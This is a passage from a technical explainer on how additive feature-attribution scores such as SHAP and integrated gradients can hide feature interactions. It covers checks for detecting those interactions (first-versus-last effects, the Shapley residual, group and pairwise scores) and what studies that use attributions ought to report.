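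| Method | Tabular data | Images |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP and integrated gradients | Close to random guessing in almost all tests | Close to random guessing |
| Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME | Much better than guessing in some tests, no better in many others | Close to random guessing |

Changing the range from 10% to anything between 1% and 50% gave similar results.

The poor results of SHAP and integrated gradients may also come from measuring each feature against a reference, which can mislead even in a model without interactions or curves. In a linear model, a feature's score is its coefficient times x − x′, where x′ is the reference, so the score's sign depends on which side of the reference the input lies. For f = x with an average of 0 as the reference, the input x = −1 gets a score of −1. The recourse rule with a threshold of zero would then give the answer "lower", although raising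 x raises the output. The other task has a similar weakness, since a feature at its average value scores zero in a linear model, however steep the slope.

Consistent with this explanation, integrated gradients generally did worse in the paper's tests with a reference of all zeros, which was the average for the tabular data, than with every feature at its minimum. No input lies below the minimum, so with that reference the sign of the score in a linear model always matches the slope. Dividing each score by x − x′ would have been a fairer test of how much information the scores contain. But Bilodeau and colleagues chose their rule to match how other researchers had used SHAP and integrated gradients to decide which features to adjust for fairer outcomes, so it is a reasonable test of that practice.

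The image results are less informative about how the methods differ. Gradients are well suited to questions about small changes, but on the image networks they did no better than SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that the tabular networks were simpler, so their gradients better predicted the output a little further from the input. They did not measure how strongly features interacted in any of the networks, so the experiments cannot show how much of the failure was due to interactions.

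They recommend defining the question and then testing the model directly on changed inputs. For a watermark of ten pixels, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of the models whose output changes by over 1% when the pixel values change by 5%, with no false alarms. This assumes a limit on how steeply the model's output can change. The method needs so many runs because it has to search for changes in all ten pixels at once, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

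### How people read the scores

Those experiments used a threshold in place of a real user. Real users may be more careful, but researchers have made the same kind of inference in published work. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study of eligibility rules for cancer trials, in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on a measure of patients' survival.

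Interactions matter more than the theorem in the cancer trials, because the proof requires features with more than a few possible values, and a trial either applies an eligibility rule or drops it, with no settings in between. With such on-off features and a single reference, a Shapley value of zero can hide an effect only if the rule's effects in different combinations cancel out. The near-zero values don't show whether this happened in the trials, but dropping the rule from several different combinations of the others would.

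People may not understand interactions even when a method shows them. In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) graded SPEX, which Yu helped create, on five levels of evidence. They credit it with predicting outputs about 20% better than scores for separate features. But they judge that complex combinations of words or phrases remain hard for researchers to interpret, and found no evidence that different groups of users would understand the results in the same way.

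Sanchez and Yu also doubt the human comparison in the original paper. Kang and colleagues had checked whether the strongest interactions in HotpotQA contained the sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. SPEX recovered more of these sentences than other interaction methods did, and in one example with 128 sentences, its top three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences. But the annotators had only marked the relevant text and had not explained how the sentences work together. A match therefore shows that SPEX found the right sentences, but not whether a reader of its output would understand that the model needs all three. Sanchez and Yu point out that nobody had reviewed the output interactively, though they too assessed the method without testing it on readers.

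## How to detect a hidden interaction and what to report

Anyone who can run the model on a few more inputs can test whether a list of scores hides an interaction. The quickest test needs about two runs per feature, and the most thorough needs all 2ⁿ values of v.

### Adding a feature first and removing it last

Adding only feature i to the reference gives its main effect, and removing only feature i from the full input gives its leave-one-out score. The leave-one-out score includes every term that contains i, so subtracting the main effect leaves the interactions:

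[v(all) − v(all except i)] − [v({i}) − v(∅)] = Σ a(S), summed over all sets S that contain i and at least one other feature.

With a single reference, the whole check takes 2n + 2 runs for n features. For ten features that is 22 runs, compared with 1,024 to compute all the interaction terms.

A non-zero gap proves that the feature interacts, but a feature can interact and still have a gap of zero, because its interaction terms can cancel. In the gate example, customer status has interaction terms of 1 and −1, so its gap is 0. The repayment record and income have gaps of 1 and −1, so checking every feature still reveals an interaction.

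The rule that rejects applicants with at least two of three warning signs is harder to detect. For an applicant with all three, each pair has a term of 1 and the triple has a term of −2, so every gap is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The same runs allow another test. Without interactions, the main effects add up to the whole change in output. Here they add up to 0, because no sign alone leads to rejection, but the output changes by 1.

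An interaction can pass both tests with four features, but not with three. For example, the function (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃) is 0 at the input (1,1,1,1) and at the reference (0,0,0,0). Removing any single feature from the input, or adding one to the reference, leaves it at 0. Its Shapley values and integrated gradients are also all zero, but adding features 1 and 2 together to the reference raises the function to 1.

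### Comparing scores across inputs

Another check is to plot a feature's score against its value, which needs no further runs if scores for many inputs have already been computed. With a fixed reference or background averages, a feature that does not interact gets the same score whenever it has the same value, so the points lie on a curve. If the feature has the same value in several inputs but gets different scores, it interacts.

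Bordt and von Luxburg plot the scores for age in a nearest-neighbour classifier that predicts income. People of the same age have different Shapley values, scattered around a general trend. The scores for age move closer to a single curve when the explanation also has separate entries for pairs of features, and then for groups of up to four. They lie on the curve when the explanation includes interactions among all ten features.

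By completeness, the output equals the reference output plus the sum of the scores. If every score depended only on its own feature's value for every possible input, the model would therefore be a sum of single-feature functions. So in a model with interactions, at least one feature's score must vary between inputs that share the same value of that feature, though this variation may not appear in the user's data. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, the product x₁x₂ gives feature 1 a score of x₁²/2 from a zero reference, and the plot of that score against x₁ is a single curve with no spread.

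Spread can also arise when the scores use conditional averages and the features are correlated, or when the scores are estimated from too few samples. Even spread caused by an interaction shows only that the feature interacts somewhere in the data, not how much of one applicant's score is a share of a joint effect.

### Reporting the additive fit's R²

The R² of the additive fit measures how much an additive explanation loses for a single prediction. The user can estimate it by running the model on randomly masked copies of the input, as Kang and colleagues did. This takes at least several runs per feature. The coefficients must be fitted to those copies, because Shapley values can predict the model's outputs on them very badly.

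This check easily detects the interactions in (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃), for which R² is 0. But it gives a single number for all the features, so the largest effects dominate it. For example, the model 10x₃ + x₁x₂ has an R² of 0.998 at (1,1,1) with a zero reference, even though features 1 and 2 have no main effects and their scores of 1/2 come entirely from their joint effect. A user who wants to know about feature 1 needs a measure for that feature alone.

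### The Shapley residual

Kumar and colleagues designed the Shapley residual for this purpose, building on a 2019 result by Ari Stern and Alexander Tettenhorst. For feature i, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Treat the 2ⁿ sets of present features as the corners of a cube in n dimensions. An edge connects two sets if they differ by one feature.
2. Label each edge that adds feature i with the resulting change in v. Label every other edge 0.
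3. Choose a number v_i(S) for each corner, with v_i(∅) = 0, so that the differences along the edges match the labels as closely as possible. "Closely" means by least squares.
4. Subtract these differences from the labels. The leftovers, one per edge, are the residual.

The number at the corner where all features are present is the Shapley value of feature i, so the same calculation gives both the score and a measure of what the score leaves out.

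If feature i always contributes the same amount c, assigning c to every set that contains i and 0 to the rest gives a perfect fit. If its contributions vary, no perfect fit exists, because the differences between corner numbers must sum to zero around every closed loop, and the labels around some loops do not.

For XOR at (1,1) with the reference (0,0), the cube is a square with four edges. Adding feature 1 changes the output by 1 when feature 2 is absent and by −1 when feature 2 is present.

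| Edge | Label for feature 1 | Best fit | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to ∅ | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Add 2 to {1} | 0 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| Add 1 to {2} | −1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Add 2 to ∅ | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 |

Going around the square from ∅ to {1}, {1,2}, {2} and back to ∅ crosses the last two edges backwards, which flips the signs of their labels, so the sum is 1 + 0 + 1 − 0 = 2. Least squares spreads this total evenly over the four edges, leaving a residual of size 1/2 on each. The corner numbers are 0 for ∅ and {1,2} and 1/2 for {1} and {2}, so the Shapley value is 0, as before.

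To compare features, Kumar and colleagues use a scaled norm, the length of the residual divided by the length of the labels, where length is the square root of the sum of squares. For XOR, the residual has length √(4 × 1/4) = 1 and the labels have length √(1 + 1) = √2, so the scaled norm is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

For AND, feature 1 contributes 0 alone and 1 when feature 2 is present. The labels sum to −1 around the square, so each edge has a residual of size 1/4. The residual has length √(4 × 1/16) = 1/2, the labels have length 1, and the scaled norm is 0.5. (The definition in the paper could also mean dividing by the changes on all the edges, including those that add feature 2. That would give 0.5 for XOR and 0.35 for AND.)

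For any two features, if one of them contributes p when the other is absent and q when it is present, the scaled norm is

|p − q| / (2√(p² + q²)).

The residual's scaled norm is largest, at 0.71, when the contributions are equal and opposite. It is 0.69 for the light level in the occupancy example, so a user who checked the residual would have reason not to trust light's near-zero score. The scaled norm is 0.5 for both an AND and an OR, so the residual shows that a feature interacts but not how.

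The table compares the checks on five models, each with an input of ones and a reference of zeros.

| Model | Feature | Effect when added first | Effect when removed last | R² of additive fit | Scaled residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND of two | Either | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| XOR of two | Either | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Gate | Customer status | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| At least two of three | Any | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
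| (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃) | Any | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |

The residual detects the interaction in every row, but it requires all 2ⁿ values of v. Kumar and colleagues put the practical limit at 20 to 30 features, where v has between a million and a billion values. They left approximations to future work.

For larger models, a rough substitute is to measure how much feature i changes the output when added to random sets of the other features, then divide the variance of these contributions by their mean square. The ratio is 0 if the feature always contributes the same amount and 1 if its contributions average to zero. The square of the scaled residual is always between half this ratio and the full ratio, because v splits into uncorrelated parts, and a part that depends on k ≥ 2 features has a weight of 1 − 1/k in the squared residual and 1 in the variance.

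Each random set takes two runs, regardless of the number of features, but sampling can miss rare contributions. In a ten-way AND, a feature matters in only one of the 512 sets of other features. The first-versus-last check finds this contribution at once, but 100 random sets would miss it about 82% of the time.

Kumar and colleagues also warn that practitioners may find residuals as hard to interpret as Shapley values, and they did not test residuals on users. An applicant cannot tell from a residual of 0.71 what to change. The explanation has to include the joint effect to show that.

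### Scoring groups of features

One way to report an interaction is to give the interacting features a single joint score. In the product model x₁ + 2x₂x₃, features 2 and 3 would form a group with a score of 2, and feature 1 would keep its score of 1. The residual can confirm this grouping. Kumar and colleagues define a group's residual as the sum of its members' residuals, edge by edge. This sum is zero for features 2 and 3, so they interact only with each other.

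Sivill and Flach's Shapley Sets method finds such groups automatically. It tests one feature against all the others together, using a form of the first-versus-last check. If the gap exceeds a threshold, it splits the others in half and tests each half, repeating until it has found the interacting features. The number of tests grows only slightly faster than the number of features. Each group's score is the change in output from adding the whole group to the reference. If the groups do not interact with each other, this score is also the group's Shapley value.

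On three invented functions of seven features, the method found every group and had an error of zero, while the errors of ordinary Shapley values averaged between 0.34 and 1.14. But the comparison was bound to favour groups, because Sivill and Flach took the value of the whole group as the correct score for each member. For 2x₁x₂ at (1,1), the correct score was 2 for each feature, so any method that divides the 2 between them would have had an error above zero.

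Shapley Sets can miss an interaction when terms cancel, because it relies on the first-versus-last check. In the gate, testing customer status against the other two features gives a gap of 0 for the input (1,1,1) and the reference (0,0,0). The algorithm draws its test inputs at random, so it may find the interaction with another pair, but one draw like this is enough to miss it. The groups also depend on the threshold, which Sivill and Flach found hard to set when using conditional averages.

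Even correct groups can be too large to be useful. Sivill and Flach acknowledge that x₁x₂x₃ becomes a single group with a single score. The same happens to the gate, since customer status interacts with both of the other features. If every word interacts slightly with some other word in a neural network, the whole text could end up as one group.

Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024), in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, limit the size of the groups by allowing some error. Their method, iSHAP, chooses the division into groups that minimises

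(f(x) − Σ v(G))² + λ × (number of pairs that share a group),

where the sum runs over the groups G, v is shifted so that v(∅) = 0 with f(x) shifted by the same amount, and λ sets the price of larger groups. To narrow the search, iSHAP measures the interaction of each pair with random sets of other features present, and a statistical test checks whether the average differs from zero. Two features can share a group only if a chain of interacting pairs connects them.

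Xu and colleagues tested explanations by mixing the features of two real inputs to make a new one, then adding up the contributions to predict the model's output. For support vector machines and random forests, iSHAP had an R² above 0.9. On a credit dataset it reached about 0.9, while SHAP, LIME and a method that scores every set of features reached 0.6 to 0.7. The exact version of iSHAP handled up to 32 features within an hour, and a faster, approximate version handled hundreds.

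In an example from Xu and colleagues, a random forest correctly predicted that a 55-year-old patient with Covid-19 would survive. SHAP gave the patient's hypertension a score of +7.1 percentage points, as if it had helped. iSHAP grouped hypertension with age and diabetes and gave the group 28.8 points, of which 18.6 came from the interaction. They explain that hypertension and diabetes lowered predicted survival less for a 55-year-old than for the older patients who made up much of the data.

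iSHAP has a blind spot, though. The error in its formula concerns only the full input, so interactions that cancel there cost nothing. For the gate at (1,1,1), the three main effects sum to exactly the change in output, with either a zero reference or a uniform background. Leaving all three features separate therefore has no error and no penalty, and the explanation reverts to ordinary Shapley values, with a score of 0 for customer status. The pairwise test can fail too. In an XOR of three features, the interaction of any two is −2 when the other one is absent and 2 when it is present, which averages to zero.

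Both methods put each feature in only one group, but the gate needs customer status in two groups. Sum-of-Parts, the method of You and colleagues, allows groups to overlap. It trains one component to select groups of features from each input, runs an existing network on each group separately, and trains another component to weight and add up the results. This produces a new model, whose group scores explain its own predictions exactly but may not explain those of the original network. As You and colleagues point out, their zero-error result for grouped scores also fails if there are too few groups or the wrong ones.

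A group score also doesn't show how the members combine. The two warning signs have a group score of 1 under both the AND rule and the OR rule. For pairs, you can distinguish the rules by also reporting the effect of adding each member alone, which differs between them.

### Adding scores for pairs and larger sets

Another option is to keep the single-feature scores and add separate ones for every pair, or for every set of up to k features. Bordt and von Luxburg's n-Shapley values do this, as does the Shapley-Taylor index, which Mukund Sundararajan, Kedar Dhamdhere and Ashish Agarwal introduced in 2020. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) extends the weighted least-squares fit behind the Shapley value by adding a coefficient for each larger set.

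Bordt and von Luxburg prove that all three methods give the same scores if the model has no interactions among more than k features and absent features take background averages. Each score then equals the interaction term. The methods divide any larger interactions among the smaller sets, just as Shapley values divide pairwise interactions among single features, but each method does so differently.

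For example, the product x₁x₂x₃ at (1,1,1) with the reference (0,0,0) has only one non-zero term, a({1,2,3}) = 1. An explanation limited to pairs has no entry for this term, so it must assign the 1 to other entries.

| Method | Score of each feature | Score of each pair | Implied output with one feature present | Implied output with two present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value (k = 1) | 1/3 | none | 1/3 | 2/3 |
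| Shapley-Taylor (k = 2) | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| n-Shapley and Faith-Shap (k = 2) | −1/6 | 1/2 | −1/6 | 1/6 |
| Actual model | | | 0 | 0 |

The scores in each row sum to 1, so all the methods satisfy completeness. A reader of the Shapley-Taylor scores might conclude that each pair raises the output, although no pair does. The Faith-Shap scores suggest that each feature lowers the output by itself and that each pair raises it by 1/2, but neither is true.

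Adding scores for pairs still reduces the error. Over the six sets with one or two features present, the squared errors of the implied outputs sum to 5/3 for Shapley values, 1/3 for Shapley-Taylor and 1/6 for Faith-Shap. Faith-Shap has the smallest error because it chooses its scores by least squares. Shapley-Taylor has the advantage that its scores for sets smaller than k are the exact interaction terms, so only its scores for sets of size k include shares of larger interactions.

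Cancellation can also hide interactions in pairwise scores. Tsai and colleagues describe a task for 11 workers that needs at least two people. Each worker adds 1 to the output, but each pair subtracts 0.2 because people sometimes fail to cooperate. With all 11 present, the output is 11 − 0.2 × 55 = 0. One worker alone also produces 0, so the Shapley-Taylor scores for single workers are zero. The 55 pairs are interchangeable, so their scores must be equal, and because those scores must sum to zero, each is zero too. Faith-Shap gives each worker 0.95 and each pair −0.191, close to the 1 and −0.2 that define the task.

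A user who reports pairwise interactions should also report the R² of the fit that includes them, to show how much interaction among larger sets of features remains.

Oh (2026), in *Beyond feature attribution*, proposes a faster way to score pairs of features, called localized CBFI. It replaces one feature with random background values and takes the average drop in output as that feature's "main effect". It then replaces two features together, and their interaction is the part of the drop that their main effects do not account for. The calculation takes under a second per prediction on most of the datasets Oh tried.

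The labels are misleading, however. This "main effect" is a leave-one-out score, which includes every interaction that contains the feature, so the interaction score has the opposite sign to the usual one. With a single reference, the formula gives 1 − (1 + 1) = −1 for AND and 1 − (0 + 0) = 1 for OR. Oh calls positive values synergy and negative values suppression, which would make AND suppressive and OR synergistic.

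Oh also reports that localized CBFI separates interacting from additive features far better than SHAP's own pair scores. On average, its scores were 1,953 times as large for interacting features as for additive ones, compared with 42 times for SHAP. This ratio depends heavily on the average for additive features, which was only 0.0006 for localized CBFI. The method can still be useful for finding pairs to investigate if the user reverses the sign. It covers only pairs, and Oh tested it only on tabular data.

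### Objections to reporting more

Ten features form 45 pairs, 100 form 4,950, and 1,000 form 499,500. Sets of three or more features are far more numerous. But often most of the interaction terms are close to zero, so an explanation can leave them out. For long film reviews, for example, SPEX needed only a short formula.

Other models have many more terms of noticeable size. When Xu and colleagues computed n-Shapley values for every set of features, a single prediction of bicycle rentals had 751 non-zero scores, and the prediction for the Covid-19 patient had 2,516. Listing only the largest scores did not make the patient's explanation clear. Age and hypertension together scored +7.8 points, while age, hypertension, diabetes and race together scored −9.0. A reader has to add up many terms to learn whether hypertension raised or lowered the prediction.

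This is a good reason not to show a patient or a loan applicant the full list, but a weaker reason to show only single-feature scores, because those scores contain the same terms, added up by a rule the reader did not choose. A short list can also show how much it omits, for example by giving the five largest terms and the R² of a fit that uses only those terms.

Interaction terms depend on the reference, as the product x₁x₂ showed, so they are no more a property of the model alone than the scores are. Sarpong and Commey answer this objection for attribution in general. They argue that dependence on the reference is a failure only if the researcher hides the choice or presents the result as the only correct one. Otherwise, researchers who use different references are answering different questions. This argument applies equally well to interactions, and it gives users a reason to repeat the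 checks with a second reference before they conclude that a feature acts alone.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey turn this view into a ten-item checklist for studies that use additive attributions. They offer it as a proposal, not an agreed standard.

| Part | What the study should state |
|---|---|
| Question | The model and the output to be explained; what counts as a feature and how the scores are displayed; the reference |
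| Method | How absent features get their values; the path or the sampling of feature sets; which axioms hold; the approximation error and random seeds |
| Evidence | Whether the scores change when the model's weights or training labels are randomised; a measure of faithfulness and one of stability; known failure modes that may apply |

If a study followed the checklist, readers could reproduce the scores and see which comparison they are based on. But no item covers how much of the output comes from interactions. The closest item is the measure of faithfulness, which can be infidelity or another measure. Infidelity is the mean squared difference between the changes in output that the scores imply and the actual changes under random noise. Interactions raise it, but so does a nonlinear response to a single feature, and small amounts of noise reveal little about joint effects that build up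 over the whole distance from the reference.

One sample report describes a credit model with 14 features. It gives an infidelity of 0.012 and a correlation of 0.71 between income and the debt-to-income ratio. The correlation describes the applicants, not the model, and a reader could not tell from either number whether the model treats income differently when debts are high.

An eleventh item could cover the R² of the additive fit, the largest interaction terms, and, beside each score, the effect of adding the feature first and the effect of adding it last. Readers can often answer their question more directly from these two effects than from the score. For the applicant with two warning signs, the AND rule and the OR rule give the same score but different values for both effects.
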